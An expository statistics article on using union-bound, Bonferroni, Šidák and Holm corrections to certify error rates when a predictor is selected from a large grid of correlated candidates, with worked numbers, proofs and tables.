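# Union-bound and Bonferroni corrections for certifying many strongly correlated predictors

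## Certifying one predictor, and certifying the best of many

A performance certificate is a statistical guarantee, based on a finite set of labelled examples, that a predictor's error rate on new data is within some limit. The user picks the limit and the acceptable probability that the guarantee is wrong. Certifying a single predictor is a textbook exercise. It is harder to certify a predictor that a team has selected from hundreds or thousands by scoring them all on the same examples.

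The standard remedy, called a multiplicity correction, makes the test for each predictor stricter as the number of predictors grows. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated probability of error by the number of predictors. This is safe but often stricter than necessary, because the predictors tend to be near-copies of one another, such as neighbouring cut-offs on one score or successive versions of one model. They make nearly the same mistakes, so a thousand tests carry far fewer than a thousand separate chances to go wrong. There are several partial answers to how far a team can safely relax the correction.

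### Candidates, loss and risk

A *candidate* is one predictor, threshold or setting under consideration. The *grid* is the list of m candidates, which the team fixes before looking at the calibration data. The *calibration set* is n labelled examples not used in training, and the team scores every candidate on all of them.

A candidate's *loss* on one example is a number between 0 and 1. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The *risk* of candidate j, written $R_j$, is its expected loss on new examples, which for the 0-1 loss is its long-run error rate. We can't observe the risk, so we estimate it from the n calibration examples, using the share the candidate got wrong in the case of the 0-1 loss. The user sets a *risk limit* α, the highest acceptable risk, and a *failure probability* δ. A *certificate* is a statement that a candidate's risk is at most α, made by a procedure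 that is wrong with probability at most δ.

Grids arise when someone must choose a setting for a system after training it. The most common such setting is a confidence threshold. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), a language model answers when its uncertainty score is low enough and abstains otherwise, so every possible threshold is a candidate. Decoding settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, form another grid, and *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) jointly tunes several thresholds for sampling and rejecting answers. For models that reason at length before answering, *Thought calibration* (2025) searches for a threshold for when to stop, and *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) deploys the stopping rule that uses the least computation among those that pass the test. Zecchin, Park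 and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, treat the choice of a prompt as another such setting.

The list of candidates grows quickly when there are two thresholds to set. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) wanted to silence false heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care without silencing real ones. Their system suppresses an alarm if the predicted probability that it is genuine is below one threshold and a reliability score is above another. With 59 values for the first threshold and 15 for the second, the grid has 885 candidates. They chose among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, on a separate part of the data. Otherwise each checkpoint would have added another set of candidates.

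In the example used from here on, a team has n = 2,000 calibration examples and m = 1,000 candidates, measures 0-1 loss, and sets α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05.

### One predictor, fixed in advance

Suppose the team chose one of the thousand candidates before seeing any calibration data. Each example is then like a coin flip that lands on "error" with probability equal to the candidate's risk, so the number of errors k follows a binomial distribution. Langford (2005) notes in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* that the only assumption the user cannot verify is that the examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest.

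The test starts from the pessimistic hypothesis that the risk exceeds α and asks how surprising the data would be if that were so. The answer is a *p-value*:

$$p = \Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n, \alpha) \le k\big),$$

the probability that a candidate sitting exactly at the limit would make as few errors as this one did. A candidate with a risk above the limit would manage it even more rarely. It follows that if the risk really exceeds α, then p falls at or below any number u with probability at most u. (Statisticians require this property of anything they call a p-value.) So the team certifies the candidate when p ≤ δ, and it will certify a bad one with probability at most δ.

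In the example, a candidate at the limit makes 200 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 13.4. Its observed error rate therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/2000} \approx 0.0067$. Under the normal approximation, it has a 5% chance of falling more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so a candidate passes if it makes at most about 178 errors, an observed error rate of 8.9%. The exact binomial cutoff is 177.

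The choice of p-value matters a good deal, even with a single candidate. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) mostly uses a p-value from Hoeffding's inequality, $\exp(-2n(\alpha - k/n)^2)$ for k/n below α, which is valid for any loss between 0 and 1. Here a predictor could make at most 145 errors and still be certified. Because this p-value does not account for the small variance of rare errors, the limit is 32 errors lower than it needs to be, even before any correction for multiple candidates. A gap of that size can easily be mistaken for the effect of the correction.

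The margin below α also causes good candidates to fail sometimes. A fixed candidate with a true risk of 0.08 passes the exact test about 92% of the time, but one with a true risk of 0.09, which is also within the limit, passes only about 43% of the time.

Many people prefer to use an *upper confidence bound*, a number U computed from the calibration set that is at or above the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. For the 0-1 loss, Langford takes U to be the largest risk r at which the probability of k or fewer errors is at least δ. The natural rule is to certify the predictor when U ≤ α.

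Checking that U is at most α is equivalent to checking that the p-value is at most δ. The probability of seeing k or fewer errors falls as the assumed risk rises. If that probability is at most δ at a risk of α, it is smaller at every higher risk, so no higher risk qualifies and U cannot exceed α. The converse also holds. A candidate with 160 errors has a p-value of about 0.001 and an upper bound of about 0.091, so it passes both tests. A candidate with 190 errors has a p-value of 0.24 and a bound of about 0.106, so it fails both. Farzaneh and Simeone prove the equivalence in general. They show that, given a family of upper bounds, one for each failure probability, the smallest failure probability at which the bound drops to α is a valid p-value. Papers in this area use the two forms interchangeably. For example, Syed and Yasaei compute an exact binomial upper bound for each of their 885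 candidates and compare it with α.

### Picking the winner on the same data

In practice, the team would score all 1,000 candidates on the 2,000 examples, pick the one with the fewest errors, and report its upper bound as if it were the only candidate they had tested.

In the worst case, every candidate has a true risk just above 0.10, so none deserves a certificate, and their mistakes are independent. Each candidate makes about 200 errors, with a standard deviation of about 13, but the luckiest of a thousand makes only about 158, more than three standard deviations below the mean. The team sees an error rate of 7.9% and an upper bound of 9%, and certifies a predictor that breaks the limit. About 45 of the 1,000 would pass the single-candidate test, and the chance that none would is negligible.

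The bound's premise no longer holds, because the 95% guarantee applies to a candidate chosen without using the calibration set, and the winner was chosen using it. The winner's error count is the minimum of a thousand binomial counts, which has a quite different distribution from any one of them. Langford attaches a single condition to the bound, which is that the choice of classifier has to be final before anyone looks at the test data.

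The same effect inflates published scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied leaderboards that rank language models by their scores on a fixed set of tasks. Each model's score is an unbiased estimate of its ability, but the top score is biased upwards because a model can rank first partly by luck. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimate that the top score is too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever rewrite scores best on a small set of examples. The final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on fresh data with 16 examples, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. These gaps are larger than a single round of selection would produce, because the loops reuse the same examples in every generation.

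Selection raises the chance of a false certificate less when the candidates are similar. If all 1,000 candidates erred on exactly the same examples, picking the best would change nothing, and the chance of a false certificate would still be 5%. Real grids lie somewhere between that and independence. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the effect of selection in searches over machine-learning models on 58 classification datasets. It compared the best test score among the first candidates tried with the test score of the candidate that a separate validation set would have picked. The average gap was 0.11 accuracy points with 2 candidates and only 0.27 with 80. An earlier estimate in the paper, scaled to the standard error of a single model's accuracy, was too large. The candidates share test rows, so much of the noise is common to all of them and cancels when they are compared.

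### Controlling the family-wise error rate

To restore the guarantee, the team needs to control the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of certifying at least one candidate in the grid whose risk exceeds α. Keeping each candidate's error probability at δ is not enough. Farzaneh and Simeone give the example of 50 independent tests at a level of 0.01, where the chance of at least one false positive is about 0.395.

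Suppose instead that a procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at or below δ. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate on its certified list has a risk of at most α. When that happens, the bound holds for the user's choice however she makes it. She can take the candidate with the fewest errors, the one that needs the least compute or the one that abstains least, and she can look at the calibration data again while deciding. In exchange, the correction must cover candidates she would never have chosen.

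*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022; journal version in the *Annals of Applied Statistics*, 2025) frames the problem this way. Its method takes an already trained model and proceeds as follows.

1. For each candidate on the grid, set up the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α.
2. Compute a valid p-value for each hypothesis from the calibration set.
3. Feed the p-values to any procedure that controls the family-wise error rate at δ, and certify the candidates whose hypotheses it rejects.

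If no candidate survives, the team gets no certificate, which is the right outcome when the model is not good enough or there are too few data. Earlier methods of this type needed a single tuning parameter and a risk that only rises or only falls as that parameter increases. Learn then Test needs neither, so it can handle grids such as the one with 885 pairs of thresholds. It can also handle abstention, where the goal is to control the error rate among answered questions and the number answered varies with the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues assign a loss of α to every abstention. The average loss over all questions is then at most α exactly when the error rate among answered questions is at most α.

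Farzaneh and Simeone trained 12 versions of an image classifier and applied this procedure to them with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.2. They scored the versions on 10,000 calibration images, using Hoeffding p-values and the Bonferroni correction. The procedure certified the four versions with error rates of about 0.16, but not the four with error rates just above 0.20 or the four with error rates near 0.30. They then chose the certified version with the fewest errors.

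That version also had the fewest errors of all 12, as expected. When every candidate is tested against the same cut-off on the same examples, the one with the lowest measured risk has the smallest p-value, so it is certified whenever any candidate is. The correction therefore affects whether the team can make a claim about the winner, but not which version wins.

In a comparison in the same monograph, Farzaneh and Simeone tuned a wireless scheduler with 256 settings and a 10-millisecond limit on average delay. Over 100 random splits of the data, the setting with the lowest measured delay broke the limit in 66% of runs, while Learn then Test never broke it. Whenever Learn then Test certified any setting, it also certified the one with the lowest measured delay. With δ = 0.2, the family-wise guarantee means it should certify a setting that breaks the limit in at most about 20% of runs. So in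 most of the runs where the lowest-delay setting broke the limit, Learn then Test probably certified nothing, which explains much of its perfect record.

The procedure in step 3 can be Bonferroni, or it can test the candidates in an order fixed beforehand. Angelopoulos and colleagues noted that the p-values are far from independent, because neighbouring candidates behave alike and all candidates share one calibration set. Their definition therefore requires the procedure to keep the family-wise error rate at or below δ however the p-values depend on one another.

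## The union bound and Bonferroni, and what they assume about independence

The Bonferroni correction meets this requirement. It certifies a candidate only if its p-value is at or below δ/m, which in the running example is 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. The guarantee follows from the union bound, which holds for any events, however they are related.

### The proof

Take any events $A_1, \dots, A_m$ and let V be the number of them that occur. Define an indicator that equals 1 if V is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The indicator is never larger than V: if no event occurs both are 0, and if some event occurs the indicator is 1 and V is 1 or more. Taking the average of each side gives

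$$\Pr(A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_m) = \Pr(V \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[V] = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Pr(A_j).$$

The last step holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the terms are related. The result is the union bound, or Boole's inequality.

Bonferroni certifies candidate j when its p-value is at most δ/m. Let $A_j$ be the event that candidate j receives a certificate although its risk exceeds α. If the candidate's risk is within the limit, $A_j$ cannot happen. If its risk exceeds the limit, $A_j$ has probability at most δ/m because the p-value is valid. The union bound adds these m probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most δ.

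The proof requires only that each candidate's p-value is valid on its own, so the p-values can depend on one another in any way. MIT's *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* (2015), a set of course notes, gives the same derivation and adds that the events "can be arbitrarily dependent". The candidates can also have different significance levels, provided the levels add up to δ and the team fixes them before it sees the calibration data.

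In a table of losses with one row per calibration example and one column per candidate, the binomial p-value assumes that the rows are independent draws, but Bonferroni allows any dependence between the columns. A calibration set with fifty alarms from the same patient would break the assumption about rows, and Bonferroni can't repair the wrong p-values that result.

The proof also shows that Bonferroni keeps the expected number of false certificates, E[V], at or below δ, which is stricter than controlling the family-wise error rate. The probability of at least one false certificate is smaller than E[V] when false certificates tend to occur together, as they do when candidates are near-copies.

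### Where the belief in independence comes from

Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022) point out in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* that, "contrary to popular belief", the Bonferroni correction makes no assumption about dependence. Many researchers think it requires independent tests. *The MTHFR C677T polymorphism and protection against Legg-Calvé-Perthes disease in children*, a meta-analysis that compared five genetic models at a level of 0.05/5 each, includes the caveat that Bonferroni assumes independence. *Statistical inference in ensemble modeling of cellular metabolism*, where 275 variables needed simultaneous intervals, describes the correction as correct only if all the variables are independent.

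The first two papers were right that Bonferroni can be too strict when tests are correlated. Its guarantee still holds in that case, since the true family-wise error rate is below δ, but good candidates are less likely to be certified.

The belief that Bonferroni requires independent tests probably comes from how the subject is taught. The calculation is easiest for independent tests. *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for 'omics data* calculates the chance of at least one false positive among ten such tests, solves for the per-test level that brings this chance back to the target, and introduces Bonferroni as an approximation to that level. A teaching page titled *bonferroni correction* takes the same route because the inequality behind Bonferroni is "harder to explain". A student who first meets δ/m as an approximation to a formula for independent tests will naturally suppose that it also assumes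 independence.

The formula in question is Šidák's correction. If all m candidates are bad and their tests are independent, and each test has probability u of a false certificate, the chance of no false certificate is $(1-u)^m$. Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives

$$u = 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/m}.$$

For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the Šidák level is 0.0000513 and the Bonferroni level is 0.00005. At this δ, the Šidák level is at most 2.6% higher than Bonferroni's for any grid size. The difference doesn't affect the running example, because the exact binomial test allows at most 149 errors at either level.

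The same formula shows that Bonferroni is only slightly conservative when the tests are independent. For 1000 tests at a target of 0.05, the true family-wise error rate is then $1 - (1 - 0.05/1000)^{1000}$, or about 0.0488. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes the control as exact under independence, which is slightly inaccurate but harmless in practice.

Bonferroni is exact when the false certificates are disjoint, meaning that no two can happen together. The union bound counts an outcome once for every event that occurs in it, so it overcounts only if events overlap. For example, let U be a single random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let candidate j's p-value be U − (j − 1)δ/m, adding 1 if the result is negative. Each p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, so each is valid. Candidate j passes at level δ/m only if U lands in the jth of m adjacent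 intervals, each of length δ/m. These intervals don't overlap, so the chance that some candidate passes is exactly δ. Losses on a shared calibration set would not behave like this, but the construction shows that no cut-off above δ/m is safe for every set of valid p-values. To relax the correction, a team has to know or estimate something about the dependence.

A second misreading treats this extreme case as the general one. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) gives the probability of any false positive among m tests as exactly m times the level. At a level of 0.05, this formula gives 0.40 for the paper's largest group, which has eight tests, whereas the probability for eight independent tests is 0.34. For 21 tests, the formula gives a probability above 1. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), an online notebook, describes Bonferroni as assuming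 that false positives are mutually exclusive, but the proof does not need that assumption.

The notebook explains well why independence and exclusivity give nearly the same answer. Independent rare events seldom coincide. With a thousand independent tests at 0.00005 each, the chance of two or more false certificates is only about 0.0012, so there is little double counting to remove. A much looser correction is possible only with positive association, where false certificates tend to occur together. The blog post *The conservative Bonferroni correction* (2016) similarly notes that the actual error rate stays close to the target unless the tests are very highly correlated. That is reassuring for most scientific uses, but neighbouring thresholds on one score are an exception because their losses are that highly correlated.

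### When Šidák's correction survives dependence

Šidák's correction is derived for independent tests, so it needs a separate argument when tests are dependent. Olive Jean Dunn, the statistician usually credited with applying the Bonferroni inequality to confidence intervals, thought of the Bonferroni intervals early but assumed they were too simple to be useful. *The conservative Bonferroni correction* quotes her recollection of spending a long time trying to prove that the intervals for independent variables also work for dependent ones. She failed to find a general proof, then noticed that the Bonferroni intervals were nearly as short.

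Šidák (1967), in *Rectangular Confidence Regions for the Means of Multivariate Normal Distributions*, proved her conjecture. Let $X_1, \dots, X_m$ be jointly normal with mean zero and any correlations at all. Then for any positive limits $c_j$,

$$\Pr(|X_1| \le c_1, \dots, |X_m| \le c_m) \ge \prod_{j=1}^{m} \Pr(|X_j| \le c_j).$$

The proof removes one variable at a time. Given $X_1$, the other variables have the same spread whatever its value, but their centre shifts away from zero in proportion to $X_1$. The further it shifts, the less likely they are to stay inside a box centred on zero. So learning that $X_1$ is small never makes it less likely that the others are small too. Repeating the step for each variable gives the product on the right-hand side, so the probability that all the estimates stay within their limits is at least what it would be under independence. Šidák's level is therefore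 safe for two-sided tests with normal statistics under any correlation.

Certification uses a one-sided test, however, because only an observed error rate far below a candidate's risk can produce a false certificate. The relevant inequality, which Šidák attributes to David Slepian, appears in *The One-Sided Barrier Problem for Gaussian Noise* (1962). It compares two sets of normal variables with mean zero and variance one, using the same limits for both. If every pairwise correlation in the first set is at least as large as the corresponding one in the second, then the chance that all the variables stay below their limits is at least as large in the first set. If the second set is independent, Slepian's inequality shows that Šidák's level is safe for one-sided tests whenever no pair of candidates has a negative correlation.

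Near-copies satisfy that condition easily, but a wide grid may not. A very lenient threshold errs mostly by accepting bad cases and a very strict one by rejecting good ones, so the two seldom err on the same example. If two candidates each err on 10% of examples and never on the same one, their loss correlation is about −0.11. In the extreme case, two normal statistics with correlation −1 cannot both produce false certificates, and Šidák's family-wise error rate is 0.0506 instead of 0.05. By the union bound, Šidák's error rate at δ = 0.05 cannot exceed 0.0513, whatever the grid size or dependence.

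Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, advise physicists to use Šidák only when they can justify independence. This is stricter than the theorems require, but there is little reason to ignore it. The inequalities are about normal statistics, and Šidák's 1967 proof covers only variances that are known, or unknown but equal. For unknown, unequal variances he recommended Bonferroni, which he found very close in most cases. Error counts are only roughly normal, and the approximation is poor at the small levels that a large grid requires. In the running example, a candidate exactly at the limit makes 149 errors or fewer with probability 0.000046. The normal approximation, even with the usual adjustment for whole-number counts, gives 0.000083. That error is much larger than the 2.6% gained by using Šidák, so a team that wants a finite-sample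 guarantee loses almost nothing by using Bonferroni.

### Holm's step-down method

*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) improves on Bonferroni without any assumption about dependence. Once the procedure has certified a candidate, that candidate no longer needs to count towards the correction. In the terms used here, the method runs as follows.

1. Sort the candidates by p-value, smallest first.
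2. Compare the smallest p-value with δ/m. If it is larger, stop and certify nothing.
3. Otherwise certify that candidate and compare the next p-value with δ/(m − 1), the one after that with δ/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that is too large, and certify only the candidates before it.

The proof uses the union bound once. Suppose $m_0$ of the candidates are bad. By the union bound, the probability that any bad candidate has a p-value at or below δ/$m_0$ is at most δ. Suppose that none does. At most m − $m_0$ good candidates can come before the first bad one in the sorted list, so if the procedure reaches that bad candidate, it compares the candidate's p-value with a threshold of at most δ/$m_0$. The p-value is above this threshold, so the procedure stops.

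Holm's step-down method certifies everything that Bonferroni certifies and sometimes more. Holm gives an example with ten independent normal tests, in which four hypotheses are true, four are clearly false and two are moderately false. Bonferroni rejects both moderately false hypotheses with probability 0.439, and Holm's method rejects both with probability 0.565.

Holm's method improves on Bonferroni only after a candidate has passed. Its first comparison is still with δ/m, so it certifies something exactly when Bonferroni does. A team that wants only the certified predictor with the fewest errors gets the same result from both methods. Holm's method can help only if the team prefers a candidate with a larger p-value, perhaps because it needs less compute. Even then the gain is small on a large grid. In the running example, the limit stays at 149 errors until more than 200 candidates have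 passed, and it is 151 after 500 have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues also found little difference between the two methods on grids of moderate size.

Holm's method doesn't tighten the reported bound either because, as Holm pointed out, it cannot produce smaller confidence sets than Bonferroni. Schultzberg, who works on Spotify's experimentation platform, gives this as a reason to stay with Bonferroni, because the interval for a hypothesis that Holm rejects shows only that the effect lies in the rejection region and gives no useful number. Using a simulation and an analysis of 1,296 Spotify experiments, he estimated that Holm and a related method raised the share of experiments that led to a launch by 4 to 5 percentage points. The gain was close to zero when few of the measured effects were real.

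Holm is never more conservative than Bonferroni, and in that sense Hiltunen and Rho (2026), in *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability*, are right to list it among the methods that are less conservative when tests are dependent. But its cut-offs depend only on m and on the number of candidates already certified, so a thousand near-copies get the same first cut-off as a thousand unrelated models. Some related procedures start from the largest p-value instead and can certify a first candidate that Bonferroni misses, but they assume independence or some form of positive dependence.

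### What the correction costs

The price of Bonferroni is the extra margin that each candidate must leave below the risk limit. The Hoeffding p-value gives the simplest formula. Setting $\exp(-2nt^2)$ equal to δ/m, where t is the gap between α and the observed error rate, and solving for t gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With n = 2,000, the margin is 0.027 for one candidate and 0.050 for a thousand, so the limit falls from 145 errors to 100.

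The normal approximation is more accurate for rare errors. Its critical value, the number of standard errors by which a candidate's error rate must be below the limit, rises from 1.645 to 3.89, so the number of errors allowed falls from about 178 to about 148. The table gives both margins for grids of different sizes.

| Candidates (m) | Level per test | Critical value | Errors allowed (normal) | Hoeffding margin |
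|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.645 | 178 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 2.58 | 165 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 3.29 | 156 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 3.89 | 148 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 4.42 | 141 | 0.055 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 5.33 | 129 | 0.065 |

The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates because the chance of a deviation of t shrinks exponentially in $t^2$, so a small increase in the margin offsets a large increase in the number of candidates. Going from one candidate to ten adds 13 errors to the margin, and going from a thousand to ten thousand adds only 7. The last row corresponds to genome studies, which test about a million genetic variants. Cinar and Viechtbauer note that the customary threshold in that field, 5 × 10⁻⁸, is loosely based on Bonferroni. When candidates differ enough from one another, no method can avoid increasing the margin by about this much.

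The Bonferroni correction tightens slowly as candidates are added, but it can still prevent certification, because good candidates often have risks close to the limit. Suppose the best candidate on the grid has a true risk of 0.08. Its chance of passing falls from 92% when tested alone to about 19% at the Bonferroni level. If the other 999 candidates are near-copies that make the same mistakes, they add almost no further chance of a pass, so the team certifies nothing about four times in five. A candidate with a true risk of 0.07 would still pass about 80% of the time at the Bonferroni level. The correction matters most when the grid's best risk is in a fairly narrow band below α, which will often be the case when a team has tuned a system to do as much as possible within the limit.

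More data would solve the problem. Schultzberg lists easy planning as an advantage of Bonferroni, since one replaces the level in the standard sample-size formula with the corrected one. To give a candidate with a risk of 0.08 an 80% chance of passing, the one-sided formula requires about 1,300 calibration examples if it is the only candidate, 4,900 in a grid of a thousand and 6,000 in a grid of ten thousand. Most of the increase comes from going from one candidate to a thousand, and making the grid ten times larger adds comparatively little.

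With few examples, the correction can make certification impossible. MIT's notes point out that a test based on counts has a smallest possible p-value, and if that is larger than δ/m, the test can never reject. A candidate with no errors on n examples has a p-value of $(1-\alpha)^n$. With α = 0.10, a single candidate with no errors needs at least 29 examples to be certified, and one on a grid of a thousand needs 94. With α = 0.01, these minimums are 299 and 986.

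The count m should include every candidate the team might certify, but it need not include every requirement a candidate has to meet. When a candidate must satisfy limits on several risks, such as missed alarms and false alarms, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the largest of its p-values as its single p-value. A candidate that breaks one of the limits can then pass only by passing the test for that limit, which happens with probability at most the level of the test. So the team divides δ by the number of candidates, not by the number of candidates times the number of limits. Schultzberg applies the same logic to product experiments. With 2 measures of success and 10 safeguards that must all hold, dividing 0.05 by 12 would give a level of about 0.004, but dividing by 2 is enough and gives 0.025.

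## How conservative Bonferroni becomes when losses are correlated

Candidates evaluated on a shared calibration set can receive false certificates together. If the random draw of 2,000 examples happens to contain few hard cases, a candidate whose true risk is above the limit makes fewer errors than expected and may pass. A near-copy tends to make errors on the same cases, so it probably passes too. The union bound adds the candidates' probabilities of false certification, so it counts these overlapping events more than once.

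If the thousand candidates are identical, either all of them pass or none does, so the family-wise error rate is that of a single test, δ/m. In the running example that is 0.00005, or one false certificate in 20,000 calibration sets, although the team was willing to accept one in 20.

Between identical and independent candidates, the size of the clusters determines how much Bonferroni wastes. With V again the number of false certificates,

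$$\Pr(V \ge 1) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V]}{\mathbb{E}[V \mid V \ge 1]}.$$

The probability of issuing at least one false certificate equals the expected number of false certificates divided by the average number when there is at least one. Bonferroni keeps the expected number at or below δ. The average depends on how alike the candidates are.

### From disagreement to correlation

Likeness is easiest to measure as the disagreement rate d, the share of examples on which two candidates have different 0-1 losses. The mathematics needs the loss correlation ρ instead. When both candidates have the same risk p, one follows from the other. The squared difference of two 0-1 losses is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, so its average is d. Because the two losses have the same mean, that average is also the variance of the difference:

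$$d = \mathrm{Var}(L_1) + \mathrm{Var}(L_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(L_1, L_2) = 2p(1-p)(1-\rho),$$

which rearranges to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}.$$

At p = 0.10 the denominator is 0.18, so a correlation of 0.9 means that the losses differ on 1.8% of examples, or 36 out of 2,000. Each candidate makes about 200 errors, of which 182 are shared and 18 are its own. The formula is still approximately right when the risks differ a little. For example, suppose one candidate has a risk of 0.08, the other has a risk of 0.10, and the worse one makes every error the better one makes. The correlation is then 0.885, and the formula with p = 0.09 gives 0.878.

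Accurate predictors can agree on most examples even when their losses are only modestly correlated, because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of samples by chance, or 82% counting the 1% on which both are wrong. Two candidates at 10% risk that agree on 90% of examples have a loss correlation of only 0.44, and at 95% agreement it is 0.72. At 1% risk, independent candidates would agree on about 98% of examples. Goel and colleagues start from error consistency, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by its maximum possible value. For two candidates with equal risk, error consistency equals the loss correlation ρ.

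Because the calibration examples are independent, the correlation between two candidates' total error counts equals the correlation ρ between their losses on a single example. A model of the counts can therefore use ρ directly.

### Equally correlated candidates

Take the least favourable case, in which all m candidates sit exactly at the limit. Let $X_j$ be the number of standard deviations by which candidate j's error count falls below its expected value of 200. The candidate gets a false certificate when $X_j$ exceeds the critical value c. Suppose the $X_j$ are jointly normal and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Each can then be written as

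$$X_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,S + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,I_j,$$

where S and all the $I_j$ are independent standard normal variables. S is the shared part, the ease or difficulty of this particular calibration set for all the candidates, and $I_j$ is candidate j's individual luck.

Once S is fixed, only the individual parts vary, and they are independent. The chance that no candidate passes is therefore a product of m equal factors, and averaging it over S gives the family-wise error rate. Das and Bhandari (2019), in *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution*, use this representation, which in the present notation reads

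$$\mathrm{FWER}(c) = 1 - \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - \sqrt{\rho}\,s}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)^{m} \varphi(s)\,ds,$$

with Φ the normal distribution function and φ its density. The integral has no simple closed form, but a computer evaluates it at once, whatever m is.

For m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.9, the largest of the 1,000 individual parts is typically about 3.24, and multiplying by √0.1 shrinks it to about 1.02. Reaching Bonferroni's critical value of 3.89 therefore requires the shared part to supply the other 2.87, so S must exceed about 3, which is rare. The integral gives a true error rate of about 0.0014, compared with the 0.05 the team asked for. It also implies that when any false certificates occur, about 37 candidates receive one on average.

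A critical value of about 2.60 brings the error rate back up to 0.05 and allows about 165 errors instead of 148. A candidate with a true risk of 0.08 would then pass about 67% of the time, compared with 19% at the Bonferroni level.

The *effective number of tests* expresses the same result as a count. It is the number of independent tests that would need the same correction as the m correlated ones. If u is the chance that a single candidate at the limit passes at the correct critical value, then by Šidák's formula

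$$m_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\log(1-\delta)}{\log(1-u)}.$$

At 2.60, u is about 0.0047 and the effective number is about 11. Geneticists also use an effective number of tests, since their test statistics for neighbouring variants are correlated. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* describes adjusting Bonferroni by an effective number of independent tests no larger than m.

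The next table gives the results for a thousand candidates at other correlations.

| Loss correlation ρ | Disagreement at 10% risk | True error rate of Bonferroni | Correct critical value | Errors allowed | Effective number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0.049 | 3.88 | 148 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 10.8% | 0.024 | 3.65 | 151 | 390 |
| 0.7 | 5.4% | 0.0070 | 3.19 | 157 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 0.0014 | 2.60 | 165 | 11 |
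| 0.99 | 0.18% | 0.00017 | 1.96 | 174 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00005 | 1.645 | 178 | 1 |

As the correlation ρ rises, Bonferroni's error rate drops quickly, but the number of errors a candidate may make under the correct critical value rises slowly. Bonferroni reduces that number by 30. At ρ = 0.7, the true error rate is a seventh of what the team allowed, yet the correct critical value restores only 9 of those 30 errors. The other 21 are restored only as ρ rises from 0.7 to 1.

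The effective number of tests depends on δ as well as on the grid. For the same thousand candidates at ρ = 0.9, it is about 11 at δ = 0.05 and about 17 at δ = 0.01, because the noise specific to each candidate matters more at stricter levels. Reusing a number computed at one level for a stricter one will therefore under-correct.

Datta and Dey (2025), in *An Asymptotically Exact Multiple Testing Procedure under Dependence*, give an explicit formula that avoids the integral:

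$$c = \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{m}\right) + \sqrt{\rho}\;\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta).$$

With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.9, the two terms are 0.98 and 1.56. The 1.56 is nearly the whole margin of a single test, and the 0.98 is the added margin for a thousand candidates after scaling by √0.1. Their sum, 2.54, is slightly too lenient, since the integral gives a true error rate of about 0.057. Datta and Dey prove that the rate converges to exactly δ as m grows, but convergence is slow in their simulations. With 100,000 tests and a target of 0.05, the rate was 0.056 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.156 at ρ = 0.1. The formula helps explain where the margin comes from, but it is a poor working rule at low correlation.

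These results assume that ρ is known and the same for every pair. In practice, a team has to estimate the dependence from its own losses, which adds another source of error.

### What happens as the grid grows

Das and Bhandari proved that under equal correlation ρ, Bonferroni's error rate becomes a convex function of ρ as m tends to infinity. A convex curve lies below the straight line joining its ends, which are about δ at ρ = 0 and δ/m at ρ = 1, so the rate is at most about δ(1 − ρ). This bound is loose when the predictors are nearly identical. In their simulation with 10,000 tests, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.9, the rate was 0.00046, compared with a bound of 0.005.

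The formula can also fail on smaller grids. Dey (2021), in *Behaviour of FWER in Normal Distributions*, simulated 100 tests at ρ = 0.5 and found a family-wise error rate of 0.0265, just above the formula's upper limit of 0.025. Dey also derived bounds that hold for any number of tests m, but they are loose when correlation is high. With 500 tests and ρ = 0.9, the bound is 0.0467 and the simulated rate is 0.0028.

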